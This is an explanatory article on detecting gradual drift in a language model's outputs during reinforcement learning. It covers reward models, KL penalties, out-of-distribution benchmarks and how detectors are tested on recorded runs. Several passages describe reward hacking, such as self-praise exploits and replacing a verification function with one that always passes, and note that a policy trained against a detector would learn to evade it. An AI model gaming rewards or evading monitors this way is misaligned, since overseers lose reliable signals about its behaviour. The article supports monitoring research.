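# Detecting Gradual Drift in a Policy's Outputs During Reinforcement Learning

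## Background: what a drift detector watches during training

A drift detector tracks a language model's outputs during reinforcement learning and raises an alarm once they have moved too far from outputs whose rewards someone has checked. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, each response receives a number called the reward, and an update makes the better-rewarded responses more probable. Training is meant to change the outputs, and it does so at every step, usually by a little, so the detector has to distinguish worrying changes from the rest.

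### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. For a task such as writing a good summary, nobody can write down a formula for the reward, and asking a person to judge every response would take too long. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed learning what people want from their feedback and separately training a policy to achieve it. For the first part, developers train a reward model on human or AI judgements. They then use it to assign a reward to any response, as a stand-in for what people want.

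Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built a reward model for summaries of Reddit posts. They showed paid labellers two summaries of the same post, asked which was better, and collected about 65,000 such comparisons. Their reward model was a language model with an extra output layer that returns one number, r. They fitted it so that the probability of a labeller preferring summary A to summary B was σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 for A gives about 88%. Only differences enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set the zero point by rescaling their reward model so that its rewards for the starting model's responses had mean 0 and variance 1.

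Once the reward model is in place, training repeats a short cycle. In a small run described in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), each step drew 32 mathematics problems and sampled eight responses to each from the policy, 256 in all. The reward model assigned every response a reward. The update then compared each reward with the average for the eight responses to the same problem, and made above-average responses more probable and below-average ones less probable. The next step sampled from the updated policy. The run lasted 100 steps, and the reward model stayed the same throughout.

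Reward models no longer all output a single number. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek-V4's policy acts as its own reward model, judging outputs against written criteria. For mathematics and code, developers often need no reward model, because a program can check the answer or run the tests. The problem described next mainly affects learned rewards.

### Why the reward becomes less reliable

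Labellers can only judge responses that already exist, and most of those come from the starting model or one close to it. The validated region is the range of responses on which someone has compared the reward model with independent judgement. Developers know roughly how often the reward model errs in this region, but it also scores responses outside the region, where they don't know its error rate.

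Suppose that labellers compare only short summaries and tend to prefer the longer of two. A reward model can fit those judgements by rewarding coverage of the post, or just by rewarding length. These two rules would score a summary four times as long and padded with repetition differently, but the comparisons don't determine which one the reward model has learned. In practice, the policies of Stiennon and colleagues came to write longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the rate at which people preferred them to the human-written ones by about five percentage points.

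Training leads towards such responses for two reasons. Any change in the policy moves its outputs away from the ones people judged, and each update favours responses the reward model rates highly, including those it overrates. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) combine these reasons in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, saying that the reward model is typically inaccurate away from its training data and that the policy will learn to produce outputs in exactly that region.

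*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) formalizes this. It compares the reward model that best fits human preferences on the starting model's responses, given unlimited data, with the one that best fits preferences on a later policy's responses. By definition, the first can do no better than the second on the later responses. The two are guaranteed to match only when the later policy equals the starting one, which is typically at the first training step. Collecting more comparisons of the starting model's responses does not close the gap. The argument assumes that the reward model cannot represent human judgement exactly, which is surely right, but it does not show how large the gap is or how fast it grows.

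Their experiments address that only in part. In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model of four hidden units, the reward model's accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then fell. For language models, they retrained the reward model during the run, giving more weight to comparisons that resembled the current policy's output. In a single-seed test, this raised the share of summaries that beat the reference summary from 59.6% to 71.7%. But moving the anchor of the penalty described below, while keeping the old reward model, was enough to raise the share to 67.5%, so the old reward model was evidently still useful for training farther from the original anchor.

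Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by using a large reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large one. As they optimised a policy against a small model, its score from the large model first rose and later fell. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, conclude from a survey of the field that many reward models still perform poorly on unfamiliar subjects, difficulty levels and reasoning formats.

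Failure is not certain in any given run. Agnihotri and Kapoor's reward was the estimated probability that an answer was correct, so they could compare it with the answer key throughout training. Over 25,600 responses, the estimates differed from the actual success rates by about 7 percentage points on average, and the gap between reward and correctness did not widen. This result comes from one small model trained for 100 steps, and Agnihotri and Kapoor's own company built the reward model. When they trained only on problems that the starting model mostly failed, the reward model became overconfident, giving a mean probability of 0.28 when 17% of answers were correct. The harder prompts seem to have hurt the reward model's calibration more than 100 steps of change in the policy did.

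The direct remedy is to collect new judgements on the policy's current responses. Ziegler and colleagues did this, retraining their reward model 19 times during a run. For Reddit summaries, people preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on judgements of the starting model's responses. For simple changes of style, the extra judgements made no real difference. Judgements cost money, though, and Casper and colleagues describe a balance between refreshing so often that judgements are wasted and waiting so long that the policy reaches regions where the reward is unreliable. They also note that overoptimisation is hard to notice during training without judgements on responses from the regions the policy has reached. A drift detector is an attempt to tell when new judgements are needed without first collecting them.

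### KL divergence and the penalty for moving away

The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. Write π for the policy, ρ for the starting model, x for a prompt and y for a response. Then

KL(π, ρ) = the average of log π(y|x) − log ρ(y|x), over responses y drawn from π.

The KL divergence between the policy and the starting model is zero when their distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. Because the responses are sampled from the policy, the divergence is large when the policy often produces responses that the starting model would rarely have produced. It reacts much less to responses that the policy has stopped giving. To estimate it, developers sample responses from the policy, add up the log-probabilities of their tokens (the word fragments a model writes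 in) under each model, and subtract the starting model's total from the policy's, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training.

Ziegler and colleagues ran one experiment with a KL target of 8 nats on continuations 24 tokens long. At 8 nats, a typical response is about 3,000 times as probable under the policy as under the starting model, which averages out to a factor of only 1.4 per token.

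Developers commonly subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward, so that the policy trains on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)],

where β sets the price of a nat. The penalty keeps some variety in the responses, and it also holds the policy near what Ziegler and colleagues call "the range where r is valid". They let β vary in some runs: it rose by up to 2% a step while the divergence was above target and fell by up to 2% while it was below. Most later recipes use a small constant.

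A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, whether or not the reward is still accurate. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the large reward model's score depended on the divergence reached, whatever the value of β, so the penalty acted much like early stopping, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. They also point out that some changes add to the divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour considerably within a small KL budget, so low divergence is only weak evidence that behaviour has changed little.

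Many current recipes drop the penalty. Lambert lists GLM-5, the Kimi models from K2 to K3 and his own group's TMax, all built for long tasks with tools. He observes that rewards from a checking program are much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models are. Without the penalty, the policy can change quickly. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, the policy's entropy (a measure of how varied its choices are) fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps in a run without the penalty. A small penalty early in training slowed the fall.

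Other developers keep the penalty but move its anchor. Ackermann and colleagues measure divergence from the policy as it was when the reward model was last retrained. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results from resetting the anchor than from gradually lowering β. After each reset, the logged divergence restarts from zero, regardless of how far the policy has moved since training began.

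### The four parts of a detector

Every drift detector, simple or elaborate, combines four parts:

- The score is the number it computes from a response or a batch to express how unusual that response or batch is.
- The reference set is the collection of responses against which it compares new ones.
- The threshold is the value of the score, or of the accumulated evidence, at which it raises an alarm.
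- The rule for adding up evidence fixes how much the readings from earlier steps count towards the present one.

From here on "score" means the detector's number, and "reward" the reward model's.

The KL curve that developers already watch is a rough drift detector. Its score is the difference in log-probability between the policy and the starting model, which takes the place of a reference set. The threshold comes from experience. Lambert, for example, remarks that a very large divergence usually means a bug or a broken model. Developers add up the evidence only by looking at the plot. This may well be enough to catch a broken run, but it is less clear that it is enough when every part works as designed and the policy slowly leaves the validated region.

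Those two cases involve different kinds of shift. An abrupt shift changes the output distribution enough in one step that the new batch looks different from the ones just before it. A software fault or a new set of prompts can cause one. In a gradual shift, the distribution moves a little at every step, and each batch looks much like the last. Ordinary training produces gradual shifts more or less by design. Proximal policy optimisation, the update rule that Ziegler, Stiennon, Gao and their colleagues all used, restrains how far the policy moves from its recent version. Most published results for detectors come from ready-made shifted datasets, which resemble the abrupt case.

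### The running example

An invented run serves as the example throughout. It has 400 training steps, with 256 responses per step. A detector scores each response, and at the start the scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The mean then rises by 0.000625 per step, while the standard deviation stays at 1. The scores are independent, so the average of each batch of 256 has a standard deviation of 1/16, and the rise per step is 0.01 of that standard deviation.

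The sizes are ordinary. The batch size matches that of Agnihotri and Kapoor, and 400 steps is between their 100 and the two thousand or more batches of Ziegler and colleagues. The steady rise and the independence of the scores are simplifications. Eight responses to the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so a real batch of 256 would usually carry less information than this one.

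## What fixed shifted test sets measure, and what a test on training runs adds

Most published detector results use ready-made datasets from work on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means deciding whether a single input is unlike the data that developers trained or checked a model on. Tests on these datasets can show whether a score reacts to unfamiliar data at all, but researchers need recordings of actual runs to find out whether it would lead to a timely alarm during training.

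### The standard protocol

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the usual procedure, which comes from image classification:

1. Choose a familiar dataset and an unfamiliar one whose labels do not overlap with it.
2. Train a classifier on part of the familiar dataset.
3. Mix the rest of the familiar dataset with the unfamiliar one.
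4. Score every example in the mixture and check how well the scores separate the two sources.

Researchers usually report two numbers. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar example scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The other number, often written FPR@95, is a false-positive rate. Researchers set the threshold where it catches 95% of the unfamiliar examples, then report the share of familiar examples that it flags as well. (Some papers swap the roles of the two datasets here, so values are not always comparable.)

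Suppose three familiar responses score 1, 2 and 4, and two unfamiliar ones score 3 and 5. The unfamiliar response scores higher in five of the six familiar-unfamiliar pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A threshold low enough to catch both unfamiliar responses also flags the familiar one that scored 4, for a false-positive rate of one third. Setting the threshold this way requires the unfamiliar examples, which developers don't yet have during training, so they need another way to choose it.

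Both numbers also depend heavily on the choice of unfamiliar dataset. Long and colleagues object that labels are a poor guide to unfamiliarity. For example, a benchmark may treat a picture labelled "African bush elephant" as unfamiliar when the training data include "African elephant". Their follow-up, *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), reports that the choice of data affected results more than the choice of detection method. Some benchmarks were trivially easy, and others included practically undetectable examples.

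Their explanation is that a classifier learns to ignore features that do not help separate its own classes, which they prove for a linear classifier and idealised data. If two groups of inputs differ only in features the classifier ignores, its outputs for them have the same distribution, so no score calculated from those outputs can tell the groups apart. An unseen dog breed is therefore a fair test for a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, a photo collection whose thousand classes include many breeds, but not for one trained on CIFAR-10, which has no separate classes for breeds. An AUROC of 0.95 applies to one combination of score, model and pair of datasets, and may not carry over to another pair.

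### Grading the shift

In their first paper, Long and colleagues built a benchmark called Incremental Shift OOD, which grades images by their distance from the familiar data instead of giving them yes-or-no labels. The familiar data are ImageNet-1K, and the test images come from the larger ImageNet-21K. Long and colleagues represented every image with CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common numerical space, and split the representation into one half for content and another for style. In each half, they measured the distance from each test image to the nearest familiar image. A difference in content is a semantic shift, and a difference in style or image quality is a covariate shift. Combining eight levels of each shift gave 64 subsets, a few of which were too small to use.

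Each subset then served as the unfamiliar dataset in a test of eight existing detection methods, all applied to the same kind of classifier. Most methods' AUROC rose by nearly 40% from the smallest semantic shift to the largest. Changes in style affected AUROC much less.

Long and colleagues also fitted a straight line to each method's AUROC across the eight levels and called its slope the sensitivity. For semantic shift, the sensitivity was 6.64 points per level for KNN, which measures the distance to the nearest training examples. It was 1.27 for GradNorm and 0.79 for RankFeat. From the lowest level to the highest, those slopes amount to about 46, 9 and 6 points. Long and colleagues suspect that GradNorm and RankFeat react to low-level image features that CLIP does not capture.

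An AUROC measured on a distant dataset may therefore overstate how well a method detects gradual drift. A policy that moves gradually passes through small shifts first, and most of these methods are much weaker there. On a second set of computer-generated images with stronger styles, such as paper cut-outs, many methods detected images more easily as the style became more extreme. Such methods could presumably also flag a policy that has only adopted a new format.

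Later benchmarks refine the grading. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces ImageNet-X, which divides closely related ImageNet labels into a familiar half and an unfamiliar half. Both halves come from one dataset, so a method is less likely to succeed by recognising differences in style. *CNS-Bench* (2025) uses small add-on networks to increase a disturbance such as snow by any desired amount, and tests more than 40 classifiers on the results. It measures how well the classifiers cope, but not whether a detector flags the change. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that the labels "in" and "out" hide differences between kinds of shift, and proposes scores that can distinguish them.

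For language models, *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a different kind of graded test. Reward hacking means gaining reward through flaws in the reward signal without doing what the designers intended. The researchers fine-tuned three models on data in which 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the examples showed reward hacking and the rest were ordinary instruction data. They trained their monitor only on models from the two extremes, 0% and 100%. This is a sensible way to check whether a monitor built from clear cases works on intermediate ones. But each mixture produced a separate finished model, so the 10% model was not a later stage of the 5% model.

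In all of these benchmarks, a higher level means a different set of examples or a different model. None of them requires a detector to follow one system from level to level and decide when to raise an alarm.

### Tests on reward models and finished policies

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, applied the image protocol to reward models. They used an openly available reward model and translated the prompts, the responses or both in Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons from English into French, Spanish and German. They measured how often the reward model preferred the summary that people had preferred, and how far its confidence was from its accuracy (the calibration error).

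To detect the shift, they used the energy score, which needs only the two rewards in a comparison:

energy = −log(e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Higher values count as more unusual. The results, averaged over the three languages, were as follows.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error | Detection AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | – | – |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 63.1% | 71.5% |
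| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 77.1% | 60.2% |

Unfamiliar responses did more damage than unfamiliar prompts and were easier to detect. This is mildly encouraging for drift detection, since training changes the responses but usually not the prompts. Even so, a threshold that caught 95% of the comparisons with translated responses would also have flagged about 71% of the ordinary ones.

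LeVine and colleagues also created graded shifts by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing words, raising the probability in stages. When responses became slightly garbled, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, leaving it overconfident. When they were heavily garbled, its confidence dropped too, its calibration became excellent, and the shift was easiest to detect. The reward model's confidence was therefore most misleading at small shifts, which were the hardest to detect and which a slowly drifting policy would reach first. LeVine and colleagues stress that random word changes do not represent any real-world shift, and they tested only one reward model.

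Another drawback of the energy score, which their test could not have exposed, is that it falls as rewards rise. An AUROC above 50% means that the translated text looked unusual because it mostly received lower rewards than the English. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards higher rewards, so even if the score did well on a fixed test, it would tend to rate the outputs as more and more familiar as the policy drifted.

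Before that, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, proposed judging whole policies instead of single inputs. Their policies controlled simulated traffic or chose social-distancing rules in a simulated epidemic. For each task, they supplied one trusted policy that people had checked and found acceptable, and a detector had to decide whether another policy was acceptable or problematic. They ran the other policy and, at regular points, compared its action probabilities with those of the trusted policy in the same situation. The score was the average or the range of these differences.

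The Polynomaly benchmark contains 74 policies in five subtasks. The baseline detectors' AUROC ranged from 45% to 89%, and each detector fell below 60% on at least one subtask. A detector that used the average of one distance measure scored 88.9% on a traffic bottleneck task but 45.2% on the epidemic task, slightly worse than chance. Another, which used the range of a different distance measure, scored 88.1% on the epidemic task but 57.1% on a highway-merging task. These figures come from very few policies. The bottleneck task had nine problematic policies and three acceptable ones, so 88.9% means the detector ordered 24 of 27 pairs correctly.

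Pan and colleagues introduced the task by asking whether a detector could tell when the true reward starts to drop. Their benchmark does not test this, because its policies differ in network size and each has finished training before the detector assesses it. Unlike most OOD benchmarks, however, it requires a verdict on each policy as a whole, which a drift detector also needs to give.

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public datasets into a more recent test set of 92,761 rows in a common format. The behaviours covered range from padding an answer with superlatives to replacing a verification function with one that always passes. They asked six language models for the probability that a given transcript showed reward hacking. These detectors look for a described kind of misbehaviour, whereas a drift detector measures distance from a reference set.

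On 5,021 test items, the best model achieved an AUROC of 0.962 and, at a threshold of 0.5, flagged 3.5% of the clean responses. The weakest had an AUROC of 0.817 and flagged 35%. When someone has to act on the alarms, the choice of threshold matters at least as much as how well a model ranks responses. For the four strongest models with complete results, AUROC was 7.7 to 12.2 points lower on two datasets of long tool-using transcripts than on the other sources. Quan and colleagues caution that those datasets differ from the rest in several ways, so the length and format of the transcripts may not be the cause.

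They also point out that a detector can raise its pooled AUROC by ranking an easy hacking example from one source above an easy clean example from another. Something similar could happen with training runs. If clean responses come from early steps and hacking responses from late ones, anything that rises during training, including response length, will separate them well.

### What the protocol omits

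The running example shows how misleading a single-response test can be. By step 300 the mean score has risen by 0.1875 standard deviations. For two normal distributions with equal spread,

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where d is the difference between their means in standard deviations and Φ is the standard normal cumulative probability. At step 300 this gives about 0.55. A threshold that caught 95% of the responses from step 300 would also flag 93% of the starting model's. Anyone comparing scores in a benchmark table would discard this one.

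Yet the mean of the 256 scores lies 3 standard deviations above its starting value, because averaging shrinks the noise by a factor of 16. An AUROC comparing batch means from step 300 with those from the start would be about 0.98. By the same formula, the 72.8% that LeVine and colleagues found for translated responses corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.86 standard deviations, so averaging a dozen or so independent comparisons would be enough to produce a shift of 3 standard deviations. The conversion is rough because real scores are not exactly normal, but it shows how a score with a poor AUROC can be useful once a detector pools many responses.

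*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does test methods that pool evidence across an entire unlabelled dataset. These methods predict how accurate a classifier will be on the dataset, or at least produce a number that should rise with accuracy. Yu and colleagues applied ten of them to 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 trained models. Most worked well on artificially corrupted images, which earlier studies had used most often, but generally failed on natural shifts such as new camera locations or different image styles. This is a reason to be sceptical of success on garbled text too. The benchmark is closer to what developers want to know about a reward model, but it still presents each dataset whole and separately.

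AUROC on a fixed test set does not measure how quickly a detector would react to drift, because shuffling the examples leaves it unchanged. A detector that raises its alarm at step 50 of a training run could have the same AUROC as one that raises it at step 350.

The protocol also scores each example once, whereas a detector used during training can raise a false alarm at every step. If each of 400 checks had a 1% chance of a false alarm, a run would average four false alarms. A false-positive rate that seems very low on a fixed set may therefore be too high to be useful in practice.

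### Testing a detector on recorded runs

Testers can instead record complete training runs and replay them to the detector in order. At each step the detector receives only the outputs up to that point, and the testers do not change the threshold they set beforehand.

Recording the outputs is the easy part of a test on training runs. The running example produces 102,400 responses, which at 2,000 characters each come to about 200 megabytes of text. Some scores also require the policy's log-probabilities or internal activations, so developers must save those too or keep enough checkpoints to recompute them. Saving outputs only every 50 steps isn't worth the storage it saves, because it makes a gradual shift look more abrupt than it was and limits how precisely anyone can measure a delay.

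Next, someone has to label the onset, the first training step at which a chosen share of responses shows the unwanted behaviour. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, set the share at half. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) instead counts a model as hacking when more responses exploit the loophole than solve the task correctly, or when correctness falls below half the starting model's rate. A policy that exploits the loophole in 20% of its responses and solves the task in 15% is hacking by this rule, but has not reached onset under the *SimHack* definition. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva also recorded 325 coding runs step by step, which could become a useful test bed if they release them as planned.

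Whatever rule testers use to label the onset of drift, the labels must not depend on the detector's score. If testers identified onset by a jump in response length, a detector that measured length would look better than it is.

With an onset in hand, testers can report these quantities for each run:

- Detection delay is the number of steps from the onset to an alarm that comes after it.
- Warning time is the number of steps from an alarm to an onset that comes after it.
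- A miss is a run that reaches onset but ends without an alarm.
- The number of false alarms per run is the average number of alarms in runs that never reach onset.

Suppose the onset of the unwanted behaviour in the running example is at step 300. An alarm at step 260 gives 40 steps of warning, or 10,240 responses, and an alarm at step 330 has a delay of 30 steps. Testers can also measure delay from the moment the outputs began to change. With an abrupt shift, that moment may coincide with the onset. In the running example, the outputs begin to change as soon as training starts, so the delay measured this way equals the step number of the alarm.

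Warning time means little without harmless runs for comparison. A detector that always raised an alarm at step 5 would give 295 steps of warning in this example but would be useless. Harmless runs should include ordinary, successful training in which the outputs moved a long way and the reward remained accurate. Agnihotri and Kapoor's 100-step run might qualify. Testers can also add runs with the learning rate set to zero. The policy doesn't change in these runs, so any alarm comes from sampling noise. Testers should report alarms in successful training runs separately, because the outputs did drift and the alarms are false only as warnings about the reward.

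Researchers testing detectors on training runs also need to split the data by run, keeping all the steps of a run on the same side. Neighbouring steps come from nearly identical policies, so a detector tuned on step 200 of a run and tested on step 201 is tested on nearly the same data it was tuned on. Quan and colleagues apply a similar precaution to their fixed set, holding out whole sources and checking that no prompt appears on both sides. For training runs, it would be wise to hold out whole recipes as well, because repeated runs with the same prompts and settings may produce similar patterns in their outputs.

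### How close existing tests come

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built much of what a test on training runs needs. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on grades from a judge model, and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response contained a chosen flaw, such as self-praise. They used the grade without the bonus as a measure of real quality. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of flaw and dataset they tried.

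The researchers define onset as the first step at which the average bonus has passed one threshold and the flaw has become common enough among the highest-scoring responses to pass another. They smoothed both quantities over five steps and tried twelve pairs of thresholds. They took the most frequent result as the onset and used the earliest and latest results as the interval around it. As a check, five of the researchers labelled 120 responses from four of the runs for how visible the flaw was, without knowing which step each response came from. On average, pairs of labellers agreed 85% of the time.

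The detector is a language-model agent that reads the training logs using analysis tools and names an onset step. It can see the prompts, responses and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. The best version gave the following estimates.

| Flaw and type of task | Onset | Interval | Agent's estimate | Error in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, following instructions | 478 | 478–492 | 482 | +4 |
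| Favoured words, following instructions | 116 | 115–161 | 132 | +16 |
| Fixed format, following instructions | 301 | 301–443 | 383 | +82 |
| Favoured words, health questions | 91 | 91–95 | 86 | −5 |
| Blessing phrases and friendly tone, health questions | 68 | 68–79 | 75 | +7 |
| Self-praise, health questions | 460 | 460–466 | 454 | −6 |

The average error is 20 steps, and most of that comes from the format run, where the onset is uncertain by 142 steps. Two simpler monitors, which judged three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, missed three of the six runs. Their estimates also varied widely when Wang and colleagues repeated the test.

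These are good results for reconstructing what happened, but the agent had the complete log, so it could compare step 86 with the end of training before deciding that something had begun at step 86. A detector running alongside training cannot compare against later steps. The error measure is also unsuited to alarms because it penalises an estimate six steps before onset as much as one six steps after, although the earlier estimate is clearly better for an alarm.

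One exploratory run illustrates the weakness of before-and-after comparisons. The agent looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints and correctly concluded that the policy was hacking, but it put the onset at step 631, when the reference onset was step 116.

The published detector results also leave out the two runs in which no hacking occurred, so they contain no estimate of false alarms. Two runs would not have settled much anyway. If a detector raises no false alarm in n independent harmless runs, the 95% upper bound on its true rate of runs with a false alarm is the p that solves

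(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

If two harmless runs produce no alarms, the upper bound on the false alarm rate is 78%. With ten such runs the bound is still about 26%, so the true rate could still be one run in four. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 harmless runs without an alarm.

### Where fixed sets are better

The main argument for fixed sets is that they require none of those training runs. Wang and colleagues used roughly 2,000 hours of H100 computing for their training experiments, while running their agent on a finished log cost about five cents. Fixed sets also let everyone score the same examples, which makes differences between published results easier to interpret. They can also provide a larger sample, since Quan and colleagues had thousands of test items and a run-based study may have six runs.

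Fixed shifted test sets also often have clearer labels. It is easy to tell whether a summary is in French, but the onset of the format flaw could reasonably be placed anywhere from step 301 to step 443. Because researchers build the shift themselves, they can also change one thing at a time. LeVine and colleagues could separate the effects of unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses, whereas in a training run several properties of the responses usually change together.

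Replaying runs is also limited because the recorded policy cannot react to the detector. If developers penalised whatever the detector flagged, later outputs would differ from the recorded ones. Pan and colleagues warn that a policy trained against a detector will be optimised to get past it, so such a detector has to withstand deliberate evasion, which neither a fixed set nor a replay tests.

Fixed sets are therefore useful for screening scores. If a score's average hardly moves under a large, relevant shift, pooling more responses will not help a detector that tracks the average, so there is little point in testing it on training runs. Testers can try the scores that pass on an artificial stream before replaying a real run. With the energy score and the translated summaries, for instance, they could begin with batches of 256 English comparisons and, about every five steps, replace one more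 comparison per batch with a translated one. The average would then rise at about the pace of the running example, from a known starting point. But this stream changes a few examples completely and leaves the rest alone, while a policy may change all its responses slightly, and a score may react differently to these two kinds of change.

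## How a policy's outputs move from step to step

An artificial stream is a useful test only if it changes roughly as a policy does. To a first approximation, the training objective makes the odds of a favoured response grow by a constant factor at every step. Even so, the share of responses that show a particular behaviour can stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly.

### Where the objective leads

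If the policy could take any form at all, the best one under the KL-penalised reward described earlier, with starting model ρ and penalty weight β, would be

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. The proof is a short rearrangement. For any policy π,

average of [r − β log(π/ρ)] = β log Z − β KL(π, π*).

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, and the second lowers the total unless π equals π*, so no policy does better than π*.

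For two responses A and B to the same prompt, Z cancels, and the odds of A against B change by a factor of exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). If β is 0.1 and A's reward is higher by 0.5, the factor is e^5, or about 148. A response with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) calls this reweighting exponential tilting and treats it as an idealised form of training with a KL penalty. Developers can't calculate π* directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so they move the policy towards π* through many small updates.

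### The path taken

Suppose each update solves a small version of the same problem, maximising the reward minus a charge of 1/η for each nat of divergence from the current policy. Here η acts as a step size. By the formula above, one update multiplies each response's probability by exp(ηr) and rescales. With no charge for distance from the starting model, the policy after t updates is proportional to

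ρ(y|x) · exp(tη · r(x, y)).

The log-odds of A against B (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) therefore rise by η(r(A) − r(B)) at every step. If the penalty for leaving the starting model also applies, each update closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap to π*, so the log-odds rise by less each time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives a related step-by-step rule for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common update method that compares responses to the same prompt. If the success rate settles under that rule, it settles at a fixed point, a value that further updates leave unchanged.

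*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves a version of the exponential path for rewards from a checking program. Liu models the policy as a mixture of solution strategies that all problems share, and each strategy's share grows with the exponential of its average success rate. GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses, so it does not follow the path exactly. In Liu's numerical checks on this simplified model, the probabilities under GRPO differed from the best-fitting exponential path by less than 0.0003. A language model's parameters affect many responses at once, so training may not be able to raise one response's odds without changing others.

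### A steady rise that looks like a jump

The same reasoning applies to a whole class of responses, such as those containing self-praise. If p is the share of responses showing the behaviour, then under the idealised update the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)) rise at each step by about

η × (average reward with the behaviour − average reward without it).

*Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) shows that when rewards are 0 or 1, multiplying each response's probability by exp(b × reward) adds exactly b to the log-odds of success, unless the success rate is already 0 or 1.

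The table below shows a hypothetical behaviour that appears in 0.1% of responses at the start and whose log-odds rise by 0.05 per step. The last column gives the KL divergence from the starting model, assuming nothing else about the responses changes.

| Step | Log-odds | Share of responses | Expected number in a batch of 256 | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.91 | 0.1% | 0.3 | 0 |
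| 40 | −4.91 | 0.7% | 1.9 | 0.01 |
| 79 | −2.96 | 5% | 13 | 0.15 |
| 100 | −1.91 | 13% | 33 | 0.5 |
| 138 | −0.01 | 50% | 128 | 2.7 |
| 160 | 1.09 | 75% | 192 | 4.6 |
| 197 | 2.94 | 95% | 243 | 6.4 |

The behaviour takes 79 steps to gain its first five percentage points and another 118 to gain the next 90. It gains 0.005 points a step at the start and 1.25, or 250 times as much, when its share reaches 50%. Someone looking at a plot of the share would probably think something happened around step 100, although the pressure on the policy has been constant since step 0.

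The divergence is just as uninformative early on. At step 79, one response in twenty already shows the behaviour, but the divergence is only 0.15 nats. Even if every response showed it, the divergence would only reach log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is still below the 8-nat target that Ziegler and colleagues used.

Other behaviours can rise and fall within the same run. Suppose that plain answers, padded answers and a rare trick earn rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and that each extra unit of reward adds 0.05 per step to the log-odds of one behaviour over another. If their shares start at 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%, padding grows at first because it earns more than the average response. It peaks at 62% near step 68, then falls as the trick replaces it. By step 136 padding is back at 9.9%, but the trick is at 90% and plain answers are at 0.1%. A detector that compared only the share of padded answers at the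 start and at step 136 would show no change.

Since the shares must add up to one, an increase in one means a decrease in at least one other. Liu proves that if each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy can, every update that raises the average success rate must lower the success rate on at least one problem. That assumption is strong, but the result is a reason to expect some prompts to get worse while the average reward is rising.

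### Why the rate changes

The rate may not stay constant in real training, most directly because the reward gap in the formula can change. A shortcut's advantage shrinks if ordinary answers improve and grows if the policy learns to combine the shortcut with good answers.

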